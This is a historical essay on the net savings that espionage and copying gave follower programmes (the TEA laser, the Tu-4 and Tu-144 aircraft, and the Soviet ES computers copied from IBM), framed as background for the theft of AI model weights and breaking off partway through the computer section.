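# How much time and money copying and espionage saved follower programmes, and what this suggests about stolen AI model weights

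## What a stolen design can save, and what it costs to use

Technological espionage is the taking of a rival's designs, documents, samples or know-how without consent. States and firms that trail a leader have used it, alongside open copying, to catch up sooner or more cheaply than their own research would allow. The usual example is the Soviet atomic bomb, first tested in 1949, whose designers had American plans from spies. It is harder to establish how much time or money such a theft saves than whether it happened, because building a working weapon, aircraft or chip takes much more than a drawing. The question of how much theft saves now arises again with artificial intelligence, where a thief could take a trained model's weights (the learned numbers that, with the code to run them, make up the model) and run them as they are.

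### The stages of a programme

A follower is a state or firm that tries to reach a capability another already has. It has roughly six stages of work to get through:

1. Choosing a direction: settling which technical approach to pursue, and whether the thing can be done at all.
2. Design: the calculations, drawings and specifications.
3. Prototype: building one example that works.
4. Series production: making it in numbers, at a tolerable cost and with few rejects.
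5. Reliable operation: keeping it working in the hands of ordinary users, with spare parts, maintenance and trained crews.
6. The next generation: improving or replacing it once the leader has moved on.

In real programmes these stages overlap and repeat, but separating them still helps to identify vague claims. Drawings reduce the work of design and perhaps of building the prototype. A captured sample lets engineers measure parts and shows them that the approach works. Neither provides the machine tools, the alloys or the mechanics. "The theft saved five years" means little unless we know which five years of work it removed and whether anything else was delaying the programme.

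### Net saving

The time or money that a stolen design removes from the stage it covers is the gross saving. Against it stands the absorption cost: the time, money and skilled labour the follower needs to understand, adapt and produce what it took. The net saving is what remains, and for time it is

S = T_own − T_copy

where T_own is the time the follower would have needed without the theft and T_copy the time it needs with it, absorption included. The same subtraction works for money.

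In an invented example, a follower working alone needs 3 years for design, 2 for a prototype and 4 to get into production, so T_own is 9 years. Stolen drawings remove 2 of the 3 design years, but they specify foreign parts, and adapting them to what local factories can make adds a year. T_copy is then 1 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 8 years. The gross saving is 2 years and the net saving is 1 year. If the adaptation had taken 3 years, the net saving would have been minus 1 year, and the follower would have finished sooner without the drawings.

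Now suppose the product needs components that no domestic industry makes, and that building such an industry takes 9 years from the same starting date. The follower gets its capability only when both efforts are finished. Without the theft, that takes 9 years. With it, the design and production work ends after 8 years, but the components still arrive after 9, so the time saved, S, is zero. If the component industry had needed 8.5 years, the theft would have saved half a year. Components, machines, materials, computing power and people are complementary inputs, so a theft that does not ease the shortage of the scarcest one may not bring the capability forward at all. It can still save money, because it frees the designers for other work.

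S also refers to one particular capability. A follower can reach it early and find that the leader has already replaced it.

### What the drawings leave out

Some of the absorption cost is spent on equipment and some on acquiring tacit knowledge, the skill that practitioners have but that drawings and documents do not record. The classic study of tacit knowledge is *The TEA Set* (1974), in which the sociologist Harry Collins traced how British physicists learned to build the TEA laser, a cheap gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one early in 1968 and announced it in 1970, after two years of official secrecy. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their members and later visited five North American laboratories that had helped pass on the technique.

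Nobody Harry Collins spoke to in his study of the TEA laser had built a working one from written sources alone, though several had tried, even with preprints and internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. In four of the twelve transfers he mapped, somebody moved between laboratories for a long period. Money and scarce parts were not the obstacle, since the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for items that any laser laboratory would own. A person who had already built the simpler version of the laser could build another in a few days.

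Often the source laboratory could not have written down the missing knowledge, because its own staff did not know which details mattered. One laser worked because of its transformer's inductance, which people at the time thought was insignificant. The source of another version supplied a set of equations for the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. One laboratory found the machining impossible. Meanwhile, another British group had filed its electrodes roughly from templates and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins put the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000. A further group built what it took to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not make it run, and gave up.

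Collins heard of two cases in which people tried to learn from a go-between who had "all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed. This is a problem for espionage, because an intelligence officer is usually a go-between who has never built the device either.

The one use of the publications was to show other physicists that the device was possible. The Canadians had gone ahead despite written and spoken assurances that the principle could not work. After a short note in *New Scientist*, nobody else had to settle that question. Much of what a follower saves in choosing a direction comes from the leader's announcement, so an estimate of what theft saves is too high if it includes that saving.

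How far the laser case applies to stolen weapons or chips is debatable. Collins thought the field suited his thesis unusually well because it was new and experimental. The early articles were also poor instructions, written mainly to claim priority, and a thief who takes engineering drawings and test records has something better. One later article did give scale drawings and part numbers. An American laboratory that set out to build from it began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances, which a thief can seldom do.

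Delays can run much longer. Western physicists could not repeat Russian measurements of how little energy a vibrating sapphire crystal loses until the summer of 1999, about twenty years after the Russians made them (Collins, 2001, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*). Collins blamed the failure to pass on tacit knowledge for "at least some" of the delay, so other causes may also have contributed.

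### Who can use what they take

Followers differ in how much of this they can work out for themselves. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) introduced that term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects, much as students who have learned one programming language pick up a second more easily. Research therefore produces new knowledge and also keeps the firm able to use other people's.

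A programme that hopes to catch up by taking designs can buy absorptive capacity only slowly, because much of the necessary knowledge is specific to the organisation and new technical staff take a long time to fit in. A few well-informed specialists who monitor outside work may not be enough either, since their colleagues need some of the same background to use what they pass on. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never be able to exploit new information there, however valuable, which Cohen and Levinthal call lockout. They were writing about firms, and mostly about information that others had let out, but extending the idea to states and stolen documents is fairly safe. Gustafson (1981), in *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, judged that for Soviet industry, too, absorbing foreign technology mattered more in the long run than acquiring it.

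In the limiting case of their argument, a firm's own research adds nothing to its ability to absorb a piece of knowledge, because outsiders can use that knowledge without special expertise. Few blueprints are anywhere near that easy to use.

A follower's absorptive capacity affects both terms of the formula. A strong follower has a low absorption cost, but its T_own is also short because it would have reached the capability fairly soon on its own. A weak follower has a long T_own but may be unable to use the stolen design. Net savings should be largest for followers in between, which are able to build the design but still some way from being able to produce it themselves.

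### What ordinary copying costs

Lawful imitation between firms gives a baseline. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) published the first measurements, using data on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. On average, the imitator spent about 65 per cent of what the innovator had spent and took about 70 per cent of the time. *R&D and Innovation* (Mansfield, 1984) defines imitation cost as the cost of applied research, product specification, the prototype or pilot plant, investment in plant and equipment, and the start-up of manufacturing and marketing. Imitation time runs from the start of the imitator's applied research to the day its product goes on sale.

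The ratios varied widely around the averages. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that the cost ratio was either below 40 per cent or above 90 per cent for about half the products. Nishimura (西村, 2018), in *コピーの実態*, a Japanese review of research on copying, gives the distribution from the 1981 paper. Four products cost less than a fifth as much to copy as to create, and seven cost at least as much. Seventeen took the imitator less than half the innovator's time, and fourteen took at least 90 per cent of it. Products that were relatively more expensive to copy also tended to take relatively longer, with a correlation of 0.8 between the cost and time ratios. *Innovation Versus Imitation* (1991), a survey of Swiss firms, also reported a significant correlation between cost and time.

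Where copying was no cheaper than innovating, the reason was often know-how, which Mansfield described as technical information built up through specialised experience and absent from the patents. Copying tended to be relatively cheap where research had made up a large share of the innovator's costs. This fits the division into stages, since an imitator can skip much of the research but has to pay for its own factory. For two unpatented products, the firms thought a patent would have made imitation cheaper and quicker by disclosing what they were keeping secret.

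The 65 and 70 per cent figures describe legal imitation, so they are not reliable estimates for theft. Nearly all the imitators developed their copies by their own efforts, and inside documents might have brought the figures down. The imitators were also established firms in existing industries, an advantage that a follower state may lack. For 14 of the 48 products, no imitator had yet appeared, so the figures are the innovating firm's own estimates.

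The ratios also compare the imitator with the innovator, whereas S compares the follower with how it would have done without copying. Suppose the innovator took 10 years and the imitator 7. Copying saved the imitator 3 years only if it would have taken 10 years on its own. If it would have taken 8, copying saved 1 year, and if it would have taken 14, copying saved 7.

### Estimates of a history that did not happen

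A historian with good archives can establish T_copy, but T_own has to be estimated, because the follower never ran the programme without copying. Any error in that estimate produces an equal error in the saving. In the invented case above, T_copy was 8 years. If a historian could say only that the follower would have needed between 8 and 11 years on its own, the saving could be anywhere from nothing to 3 years.

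Historians therefore use substitutes, most commonly the leader's own development time. This can be too long an estimate, because the follower knows that a solution exists, or too short, because the follower may lack the leader's industrial capacity. Schedules drawn up before the theft also help, if one allows for their tendency to be too short. Better evidence comes from a team in the same country that worked without the stolen material, or from a follower whose position at the time is known. For example, by Collins's account, a British defence laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version of the TEA laser, so complete plans of the finished device could have saved either of them at most half a year.

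Most published figures come from people with a stake in them. A spy service has a budget to defend and knows more about what it collected than about the work the factories did afterwards, so it is likely to report gross savings, perhaps valuing each document at what the leader spent to produce it. The follower's engineers have the opposite interest, since crediting espionage with saving years diminishes their own achievement. They may also be honestly mistaken. One physicist in the literature that Collins reviewed remarked that people forget within six months who gave them an idea.

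Victims may have reason to overstate or understate the value of a theft. A firm suing for damages or a ministry arguing for tighter export controls gains from a large figure, while a firm reassuring its shareholders or an agency that failed to guard the secret would prefer a small one. Victims know what they spent on the original work but usually have little idea what the thief spent on getting the copy to function. Victims in court and spy services seeking funding both tend to overestimate, so agreement between them is weak confirmation. Statements against interest deserve more weight, such as a spy service's complaint that industry left its material unused, or a designer's admission that stolen drawings saved him years.

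## Two Tupolev aircraft: the copied Tu-4 bomber and the Tu-144 airliner

Andrei Tupolev's design bureau in Moscow built two aircraft with a reputation as copies of Western designs. For the Tu-4 bomber, which first flew in 1947, the engineers had complete American B-29s and copied them part by part. The Tu-144, a supersonic airliner that first flew in 1968, looked very like the Anglo-French Concorde. Soviet agents stole Concorde documents, but how much Tupolev's engineers gained from them is still disputed.

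### Copying the B-29

The B-29 Superfortress was the heaviest bomber yet built. It had pressurised crew compartments, and its gunners aimed and fired remotely through analogue computers. The Soviet government asked for 120 of them under Lend-Lease, the American programme of wartime aid, and received none. Then on 29 July 1944 a B-29 called *Ramp Tramp* made an emergency landing at Vladivostok after a raid on Manchuria. Two more soon landed there and a fourth crashed. The Soviet Union was still at peace with Japan, so it interned the crews, quietly let them leave through Iran, and kept the aircraft. Air & Space Magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R* reports that Soviet intelligence already had manuals, photographs and stolen technical papers on the B-29, but Stalin ordered a copy only when he had whole aircraft to work from.

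His order came in June 1945 and gave industry two years. Tupolev's bureau was already developing its own heavy bomber, Samolet 64 ("Aircraft 64"), but Stalin made the bureau drop it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009), Samolet 64 was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment.

The engineers took one B-29 apart in the reverse of Boeing's assembly order. They kept a second intact for reference, flew *Ramp Tramp* to train crews and collect data, and took parts from the wreck. They measured, photographed and weighed every piece, including the wiring and fasteners, then described it and identified its materials. Draughtsmen turned the results into about 105,000 drawings with metric dimensions, and Tupolev assigned the parts to factories across the country. The National Interest's *B-29 Bomber* reports that sixty design bureaus and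 900 factories took part. In another count, the 900 includes research institutes.

Sheet metal was a problem from the start because American aluminium came in thicknesses based on the inch, while Soviet mills rolled metric gauges. Suppose an American panel was 0.064 inch (1.63 mm) thick and the mills offered 1.5 mm and 1.8 mm. The designer would have to choose between a panel 8 per cent thinner, which might be too weak, and one 11 per cent thicker, which would be too heavy. Using the thicker sheet throughout would have greatly reduced the aircraft's range. So the engineers calculated the strength each part needed and chose the gauge accordingly, and for some parts the mills had to produce new gauges. The finished Tu-4 came within one per cent of its target weight.

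Stalin insisted on exact copying because a change to one part would force changes to neighbouring parts and throw production into chaos. Tupolev had a personal reason to obey. The secret police had arrested him in 1937 on invented charges, and its chief, Lavrenti Beria, might take even a harmless alteration for treason. When suppliers lobbied for their own products, Tupolev made them match the Boeing sample. Exact copying also avoided a problem that Collins found among the laser builders, who could not tell which details of a working device mattered. But engineers who copy everything have to make many things that their industry has never made.

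Soviet engineers departed from exact copying where their industry already had something suitable. The Tu-4 carried Soviet 23 mm cannon instead of American machine guns, and it used the Shvetsov ASh-73 engine instead of a copy of the B-29's Wright engine. Soviet factories had built Wright engines under licence for years and developed their own from them, including the ASh-73, which was powerful enough for the Tu-4. The engine could easily have been the scarcest complementary input, but earlier lawful purchases had already supplied it. The remote-control system for the guns had no such forerunner. It needed intricate parts and switches that were unknown to Soviet industry, and the electronics were in many ways the hardest part of the job.

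### How much time the Tu-4 saved

The first Tu-4 left the factory at Kazan on 28 February 1947 and flew on 19 May, just within Stalin's two-year deadline. Three appeared at a Moscow air show that August. Western observers hoped these were the interned B-29s until a passenger version, the Tu-70, also flew past. The bomber entered service in 1949.

| | B-29 | Tu-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Late summer 1940 (prototypes) | June 1945 |
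| First flight | 21 September 1942 | 19 May 1947 |
| Service | June 1944 (first combat) | 1949 |
| Order to first flight | About 2 years | 1 year 11 months |
| First flight to service | 1 year 8 months | About 2 years |

Copying the B-29 saved the Soviets almost no time, if we assume they would otherwise have needed as long as the Americans took to develop it. They were four years and eight months behind at first flight and about five years behind at entry into service, so the lag did not shrink. Descriptions of the Tu-4 as a two-year feat, such as CBS News' *'Piece By Piece'*, cover only the time up to first flight.

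However, the American development time is a poor guide to how long the Soviet Union would have taken without copying. The American programme had wartime priority and cost about $3 billion, more than the Manhattan Project, and Boeing flew its first aircraft before many of the key systems were designed. The first Tu-4 was a production aircraft, one of twenty built for the acceptance trials, so the Soviet programme was further advanced at first flight than the American one had been. The Soviet Union also began with a weaker industry. It had led the world in large bombers in the 1930s but turned to smaller aircraft during the German invasion.

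Samolet 64 is a better guide. It came from the same bureau in the same year, and it was late. It lacked bombing and navigation equipment, which suggests that the bottleneck was electronics and instruments more than the airframe. The interned B-29s contained working samples of that equipment, so copying the whole aircraft helped with the shortage in a way that airframe drawings would not have. That makes a net saving of several years plausible. Air & Space Forces Magazine claims that without the Tu-4 the Soviet Union could not have delivered nuclear weapons "for many years", and Air & Space Magazine says the copy took a fraction of the time a Soviet design would have taken. Neither gives a number or says how long Samolet 64 would have needed, so the several-year estimate is no better than informed opinion.

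There is also some doubt about what capability the Soviet Union gained with the Tu-4. Air & Space Magazine describes it as an intercontinental bomber able to strike New York, but the Tu-4 lacked true intercontinental range. It did drop a Soviet atomic bomb in a test on 18 October 1951. Factories built 847, and by 1950 more than 270 were with the long-range bomber regiments.

Much of the money spent on absorbing the design built skills and industries that outlasted the aircraft. Workers at Kazan had to learn new skills, and suppliers had to learn to make plastics, synthetic fabrics, lubricants and electronics that they had never produced. *An American in Moscow*, published by the Canadian museum organisation Ingenium, mentions severe problems at the many factories involved. The Tu-70 airliner, which flew in November 1946 with some parts from the interned aircraft, had the first pressurised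 fuselage in the Soviet Union. The bureau then enlarged the design on its own. Its Tu-85 of 1951 was over 50 per cent heavier than the Tu-4 and had nearly twice the range, though the government cancelled it in favour of the Tu-95, whose turboprop engines made it much faster. In his Air & Space Forces Magazine article, Walter Boyne, a former director of the US National Air and Space Museum, considers this education of the whole industry the project's most important result, and he adds that the Soviet space programme later adopted the way Tupolev had managed it. The claim about management is hard to check, but the Tu-70 and Tu-85 support the rest. In Cohen and Levinthal's terms, the copying built absorptive capacity, a benefit that is not counted in the saving on the Tu-4 alone.

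### What Soviet agents took from Concorde

Britain and France signed the agreement to build Concorde in 1962. A Soviet magazine had published the idea of a supersonic airliner in January of that year, and the Soviet government approved the Tu-144 in July 1963. FlightGlobal reports that the government told Tupolev his aircraft should fly before Concorde, although the Concorde programme had started earlier. Tupolev's son Alexei led the design team.

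Several espionage cases from these years are well documented. In late 1964 French police caught Herbert Steinbrecher, an East German who had taken a job in a French aircraft factory. On 1 February 1965 French counter-intelligence arrested Sergei Pavlov, the head of the Paris office of the Soviet airline Aeroflot. He was carrying drawings of Concorde's landing gear and brakes, and France expelled him. In March 1977 the French arrested Serge Fabiew, who had worked for Soviet military intelligence since the early 1960s, and a court sentenced him to twenty years in prison. In messages that were later decoded, Moscow had congratulated him on obtaining the complete plans of Concorde. He is thought to have obtained them in the mid-1960s, when the design was still changing, so the "complete plans" would have been early development drawings.

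Other stories are uncertain. *The Cold War Race to Build the Concorde* (Klein, 2016) cites a declassified CIA report that two Czechoslovak priests helped smuggle out microfilm in toothpaste tubes on the Ostend–Warsaw Express. A French court did jail two Czechoslovak agents in 1967, but the men had only dressed as priests.

In Britain, an electrician named James Doyle announced in 1971 that he had sold the Russians details of Concorde's electronics, including the system that warned pilots of faults. According to Lawson's *The Concorde spy who sold secrets to Russia*, the Attorney General decided that a prosecution was unlikely to succeed. It is unknown whether Doyle passed on anything of value, or anything at all.

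The best known of them is Agent Ace, an aeronautical engineer whom the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, reportedly recruited in 1967. He is credited with handing over some 90,000 pages of technical documents. The evidence comes from Vasili Mitrokhin, a senior archivist in the KGB's foreign intelligence service from 1972 to 1984. According to the Churchill Archives Centre's *The Papers of Vasiliy Mitrokhin (1922–2004)*, he secretly took handwritten notes from the files and smuggled them out each evening. He was well placed to know, but historians have his notes and not the documents Ace handed over. The page count may also have been miscopied at some point, since The Independent printed it as 900,000.

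Even if 90,000 is right, the pages were not all about Concorde. Slashdot's *How the Concorde Plans Were Secretly Given To the Russians* relays a press report that they covered several new aircraft, including the British Super VC-10 and the American Lockheed L-1011. Accounts also differ on where Ace worked. Klein says he worked at the British Aircraft Corporation, which was building Concorde, but the historian Calder Walton, who identified him from Mitrokhin's archive, says he was an engineer at the airline British European Airways. An airline engineer might see papers on aircraft from several makers, which would explain the mixture, but he would be less likely to see a manufacturer's unsolved design problems. The number of pages the KGB received also doesn't show how much Tupolev's bureau could use.

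### Which documents came in time

The bureau finished the Tu-144 prototype in the middle of 1968, had it ready to fly by mid-December, and waited until 31 December for suitable weather. It must have settled the main design well before 1968. Papers from Steinbrecher, Pavlov or Fabiew could have arrived soon enough to influence that design. The material Pavlov is known to have carried concerned the landing gear and brakes, which matter but do not determine an aircraft's shape.

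Ace's papers came too late for most of this. He was recruited in 1967, about eighteen months at most before the prototype was complete, and *Professor Unmasks Russian Spy Who Stole the Secrets of Concorde* (Farber, 2023) dates the handover to the 1970s. Doyle started work at the British Aircraft Corporation in November 1967. Neither Ace's spying nor Doyle's can explain why the Tu-144 flew two months before Concorde, although popular accounts link the espionage to the earlier flight.

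Both men could have influenced the production aircraft, which differed greatly from the prototype. Tupolev's bureau gave it a new wing and undercarriage, moved the engines, and added canards, small retractable wings behind the cockpit that provide lift at low speed. But the new wing has a well-documented Soviet origin. The Mikoyan bureau had flight-tested a small version of the Tu-144's wing on a MiG-21 fighter. The results came too late for the prototype and led to a complete redesign for the production model.

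### The two airliners compared

| | Concorde | Tu-144 |
|---|---|---|
| Wing | Curved delta with conical camber (a downward curve of the leading edge that grows towards the tip) | Prototype: curved delta without conical camber. Production: double delta, cambered along both span and chord, with canards |
| Engines at supersonic cruise | No afterburner | Continuous afterburner; none on the last version, the Tu-144D |
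| Range | 6,470 km | About 3,500 km; 5,330 km for the Tu-144D |
| Air intakes | Short | About twice as long |
| Engine control | Electronic, from the British firm Lucas | Tupolev could not obtain the Lucas system |

The engines were the Tu-144's most serious problem. An afterburner greatly increases fuel consumption by burning extra fuel in the exhaust. Soviet studies had shown that such an airliner needed engines that burned no more than 1.2 kg of fuel an hour for each kilogram of thrust at cruise. The Kuznetsov engine on the first production model burned 1.81 kg, about 50% more. According to FlightGlobal, this left the aircraft with a range of about 3,500 km, when the specification had asked for more than 6,500 km. On the route from Moscow to Khabarovsk in the Far East, it would have had to land on the way, losing the time advantage that justified supersonic flight.

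Farber lists designs for Concorde's Olympus 593 engine among the papers that Ace passed on. If Ace did pass them on, they had no visible effect. The engine that finally came close to the requirement, at 1.22 kg, was the Kolesov RD-36-51, which Soviet engineers had begun developing in 1964, before Ace's recruitment. It also had an unusual type of exhaust nozzle that Concorde's designers had studied and rejected. Drawings of a jet engine do not supply the alloys or manufacturing skill needed to build it, and in this respect a 1960s airliner was harder to copy than a 1940s bomber. The same difficulty arises with modern fighters.

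The intakes are even harder to reconcile with copying. At twice the speed of sound, air has to slow down before it enters the engine, and movable ramps in the intake control this. Concorde's engineers spent more than half of their wind-tunnel time on the intakes and their control system, according to *Tu 144D*, an undated web article. Jean Rech of Sud Aviation, the French partner in Concorde, thought the Soviet intakes were so long because their designers wrongly believed that air needs a long duct to even out disturbances in its flow. The Concorde files contained the right answer, so Tupolev's engineers either did not receive it or could not use it.

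Tupolev's own earlier work explains much of the Tu-144's resemblance to Concorde. The aircraft profile *Tupolev Tu-144* traces the design to the Tu-125 and Tu-135, two supersonic bombers that the bureau had studied but never built. Those studies gave its engineers experience with heating, engine inlets and the aerodynamics of flight at twice the speed of sound. Separate teams with the same task also tend to reach similar shapes, and Hackaday points out that American designs of the time had delta wings too.

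### Crashes and passenger service

On 3 June 1973 a production Tu-144 broke up during a display at the Paris Air Show, killing all six crew and eight people on the ground. A year later the French and Soviet governments declared that they could not determine the cause. In a television documentary whose transcript Bell (1999) reprints in part, the French investigator Jean Forestier admitted that nobody had told the Soviet crew about a French Mirage fighter in the air at the time. The Mirage may have been there to photograph the canards, and the pilot may have dived to avoid it. Some Soviet specialists blamed the structure. The bureau had machined parts from large slabs of alloy, many over 19 metres long, and nothing would stop a crack from spreading once it started at a hidden flaw. One specialist wrote that the aircraft broke under a load below its design limit. The two explanations are compatible,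 since a sudden dive could have broken a weak airframe.

Passenger service between Moscow and Alma-Ata in Kazakhstan began on 1 November 1977. On 23 May 1978 the first Tu-144D caught fire on a test flight and crash-landed, killing two engineers. The last passenger flight was on 1 June, seven months after the first.

Sources disagree about how many passenger flights the Tu-144 made. NASA, which later used a Tu-144 for research, gives 102. FlightGlobal and The Moscow Times' *The Tu-144* both give 50 return trips, or 100 flights, with about 3,200 passengers. In other accounts, only 55 of about 102 commercial flights carried passengers, and the rest carried mail and freight. The timetable supports the figure of 55, because Aeroflot scheduled one return trip a week, which allows for about 60 flights in seven months before cancellations. The 50 return trips probably include the mail and freight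 flights.

The Tu-144s were unreliable throughout those 102 flights, with more than 226 failures, 80 of them in the air. Alexei Tupolev and two deputy ministers had to inspect the aircraft and approve it before each scheduled departure.

### Asking the West for help

Soviet officials also tried to get some of the missing technology openly. They asked Lucas for help with electronic engine controls and the makers of Concorde for help with the intakes. In late 1978, after passenger flights had stopped, they sent a much longer list of requests that included de-icing equipment. According to a post on the forum Zona Militar, the first approach came in 1977 and the British government turned it down. The only sources for these details are this post and *Tu 144D*, and neither is strong. But several other accounts agree that Lucas could not sell its controls to Tupolev because they also had military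 uses.

If the requests happened as described, they are the best evidence of what the espionage had achieved by then. A state does not willingly ask its rival for help with a prestige project, so the Soviets probably asked because they needed it. The requests covered engine controls and intakes, which a complete set of Concorde plans should have included. Even if the Soviets had the plans and wanted only the hardware because their own industry could not build it, the stolen papers had not solved that problem.

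### False plans

There is no good reason to think that false Concorde data caused the Paris crash, though somebody may have passed the Soviets bad drawings. The popular story that Western intelligence caused the crash by feeding them such data goes back at least to 2 October 1981. On that day a former spy said on the BBC programme *Newsnight* that the Soviets may have received incorrect information and that this may have contributed to the crash. For the story to be true, Tupolev's engineers would also have had to build the false figures into a load-bearing part and miss the error in their own calculations. The wing that failed in Paris was the redesigned Soviet one, and the weakness of the machined slabs is enough to explain the crash without sabotage.

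### How much the stolen papers contributed

Klein makes the strongest case for theft, arguing that the Soviets were years behind in engines and aviation technology, could catch up only through espionage, and flew first thanks to the spy ring. Hackaday argues instead that an overburdened team under political pressure could make only limited use of stolen blueprints. Alexander Poukhov, one of the Tu-144's engineers, said in 1998 that the aircraft had been ten or even fifteen years ahead of what the country could do. His role gave him reason to play down espionage, but the remark is also unflattering to the design bureau.

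The evidence favours Hackaday's side, though some information remains secret. The timing almost rules out Ace as a source for the prototype, and the engines, intakes and production wing all differ from Concorde's in ways that would be strange in a copy. The early thefts may have saved some work on the landing gear and brakes, or reassured the designers that their general layout was sound. That might have saved months of design time. No source gives a measured figure, and claiming a larger saving would require evidence that the Soviet aircraft used particular Concorde solutions.

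The early first flight has simpler explanations. FlightGlobal reports that Alexei Tupolev could draw more than 1,000 specialists from other aviation programmes. Concorde's builders also postponed its first flight from February 1968 to March 1969 to test components more thoroughly. Without that delay, the Tu-144 would have flown ten months after Concorde. The Tu-144 needed the Kolesov engine to achieve a longer range, and that engine did not fly on a Tu-144 until November 1974. The thefts could have sped up the development of a capable airliner for regular service, but the Tu-144 never became one. An airframe cracked at 70 per cent of its design load during strength tests in 1976, three years after the Paris crash and several months after the aircraft had begun carrying mail.

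## The Soviet ES computers, copied from IBM

While Tupolev's engineers were working on the Tu-144, Soviet planners decided to copy an entire family of computers, IBM's System/360. They named the copies the ES series, from the Russian for "Unified System", though Western analysts usually called it Ryad, Russian for "row". The Soviet Union and five East European allies designed and built the machines together, and the series lasted into the late 1980s. Getting the design was the easy part, because IBM had published much of it.

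### One architecture for many machines

IBM announced the System/360 in 1964 and delivered the first machines in 1965. The models differed in speed, memory and price but shared one architecture, meaning the instructions, data formats and connections that programs and attached devices rely on. A program written for one model would run on any other with enough memory, even though their circuits could be quite different. Most models carried out each instruction as a stored sequence of smaller steps, called a microprogram, which engineers wrote to suit that model's circuits.

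Soviet computers were mostly incompatible with one another. The CIA's declassified study *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) reported that manufacturers left customers to write much of their own software, and that two machines of the same model could differ so much that a program written for one was useless on the other. The study counted about 8,500 digital computers in use in the Soviet Union and more than 100,000 in the United States. Most of the Soviet machines were better suited to scientific calculation than to payroll or inventory.

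On 27 January 1967 a joint commission of the Academy of Sciences and the State Committee on Science and Technology recommended the System/360 architecture, so that the new Soviet machines could run software IBM had already written. The commission's chairman, the mathematician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn, later told the State Committee that Soviet software as a whole was at about the American level of 1960. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, by Victor Przhijalkovskiy, the series' chief designer from 1977 to 1990, adds two technical reasons. Tests showed that programs for the IBM machines needed only a third to two thirds as much memory as similar programs on the BESM-6. IBM's machines also stored a character in eight bits, while the BESM-6 used six and the Minsk-32 seven, so keeping a Soviet format would have made it hard to exchange data with IBM machines.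 According to the CIA, the planners also hoped that using a proven design would let them skip costly development and reach mass production sooner.

A government directive followed in December 1967, but officials argued until December 1969 over which foreign system to follow. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reports that a senior Academy official leaked the decision to copy IBM around 1964, when the System/360 was brand new. A decision that early is hard to reconcile with the later arguments, and the official may have been describing a preference.

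### BESM-6 and the ICL option

The best Soviet computer of the day was the BESM-6, designed by Sergei Lebedev, who had also built the country's first stored-program computer. A state commission accepted the BESM-6 in 1967. It used individual transistors instead of integrated circuits, but the fastest American machines were only a little more than twice as fast, according to the popular history *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2*.

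In 1966 the ministry had asked Lebedev's institute to plan the new series, but it was unhappy with the short report it got back. Lebedev did not believe in the idea. In 1967 he wrote that large and small machines would do different kinds of work, so nobody would need to move programs between them. Kuzminskiy (2023) finds the institute's lack of enthusiasm understandable, since the first ES computers were slower than the BESM-6 and not meant for science. The nearest thing to a Soviet family of computers was Bashir Rameev's Ural series, whose three models were only partly compatible, with the fastest performing 100,000 operations a second. The state could therefore have kept investing in Lebedev's line as an alternative, but he had not offered a compatible family.

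The other option was to work with the British firm ICL. In August and September 1969, Rameev, by then deputy chief designer for the ES software, proposed switching to ICL's System 4 or its German relative, the Siemens 4004. Both descended from a design by the American firm RCA that closely resembled the System/360. Machines were already available, since ICL had sold the Soviets four System 4 installations for nearly $5.7 million (Holland 1970, *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Volume 4, No. 9*), and the European firms were willing to help. Rameev's opponents replied that switching would waste work already done, and that IBM had much better software, which they expected to obtain despite the American embargo.

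Vladimir Levin, who led the preliminary design, thought the choice between IBM and ICL mattered little because the systems were so alike. He writes in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that the government considered buying licences from ICL and Siemens but did not provide the foreign currency in time. He was probably right about the similarity as far as programmers were concerned, but ICL could have supplied the factories with engineers who had built such machines. The laser builders Collins studied learned from people with that kind of experience, never from documents alone.

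The minister for the radio industry chose IBM's architecture in December 1969. Rameev left the project, as did Mikhail Sulim, the deputy minister who had backed him. According to Kuzminskiy, Dorodnitsyn also spoke against copying IBM in late 1969, although his own commission had recommended the architecture. Malinovsky, in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, describes the affair as political intrigue and personal struggle. Levin, responding to an earlier book by Malinovsky, says the quarrel involved only a few people.

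### Manuals, machines and software

The Soviets did not have to steal the architecture. IBM had to document its computers for customers worldwide, and ordinary Soviet bookshops sold translations of some of its manuals. Patents protected particular circuits and devices but not the architecture itself. Amdahl in the United States and Fujitsu and Hitachi in Japan also built machines that ran IBM programs.

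IBM's computers and internal documents were harder to get. Western governments had approved some System/360s for export to Eastern Europe, where Soviet engineers could inspect them. In 1973 the CIA thought that secret purchases of embargoed machines and papers "may have" helped too. IBM computers were on the Soviet intelligence services' shopping lists, and Davis and Goodman's *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers* (1978) cites a magazine report on a man who re-exported IBM hardware to Russia. But according to Levin's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, the lead institute in Moscow started up its first System/360, a second-hand one, only in 1971. Engineers in Minsk had already built a prototype of the smallest Soviet model, the ES-1020, by 1970.

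The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) concluded that IBM's technical documents, both public and confidential, had helped the Soviet designers more than its hardware had. One reason was that the early System/360 used hybrid circuits, which combine separate tiny components on a base, while the Soviet designers used integrated circuits made from a single piece of silicon. They had to work out the detailed logic again, and no ES model exactly matched an IBM one.

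How much IBM software they could use depended on how close it was to the circuits:

- The microprograms were practically useless, because the Soviet parts ran at different speeds. The designers may have tried IBM's anyway on the ES-1020, which could explain why the first machines failed. In the end they wrote their own.
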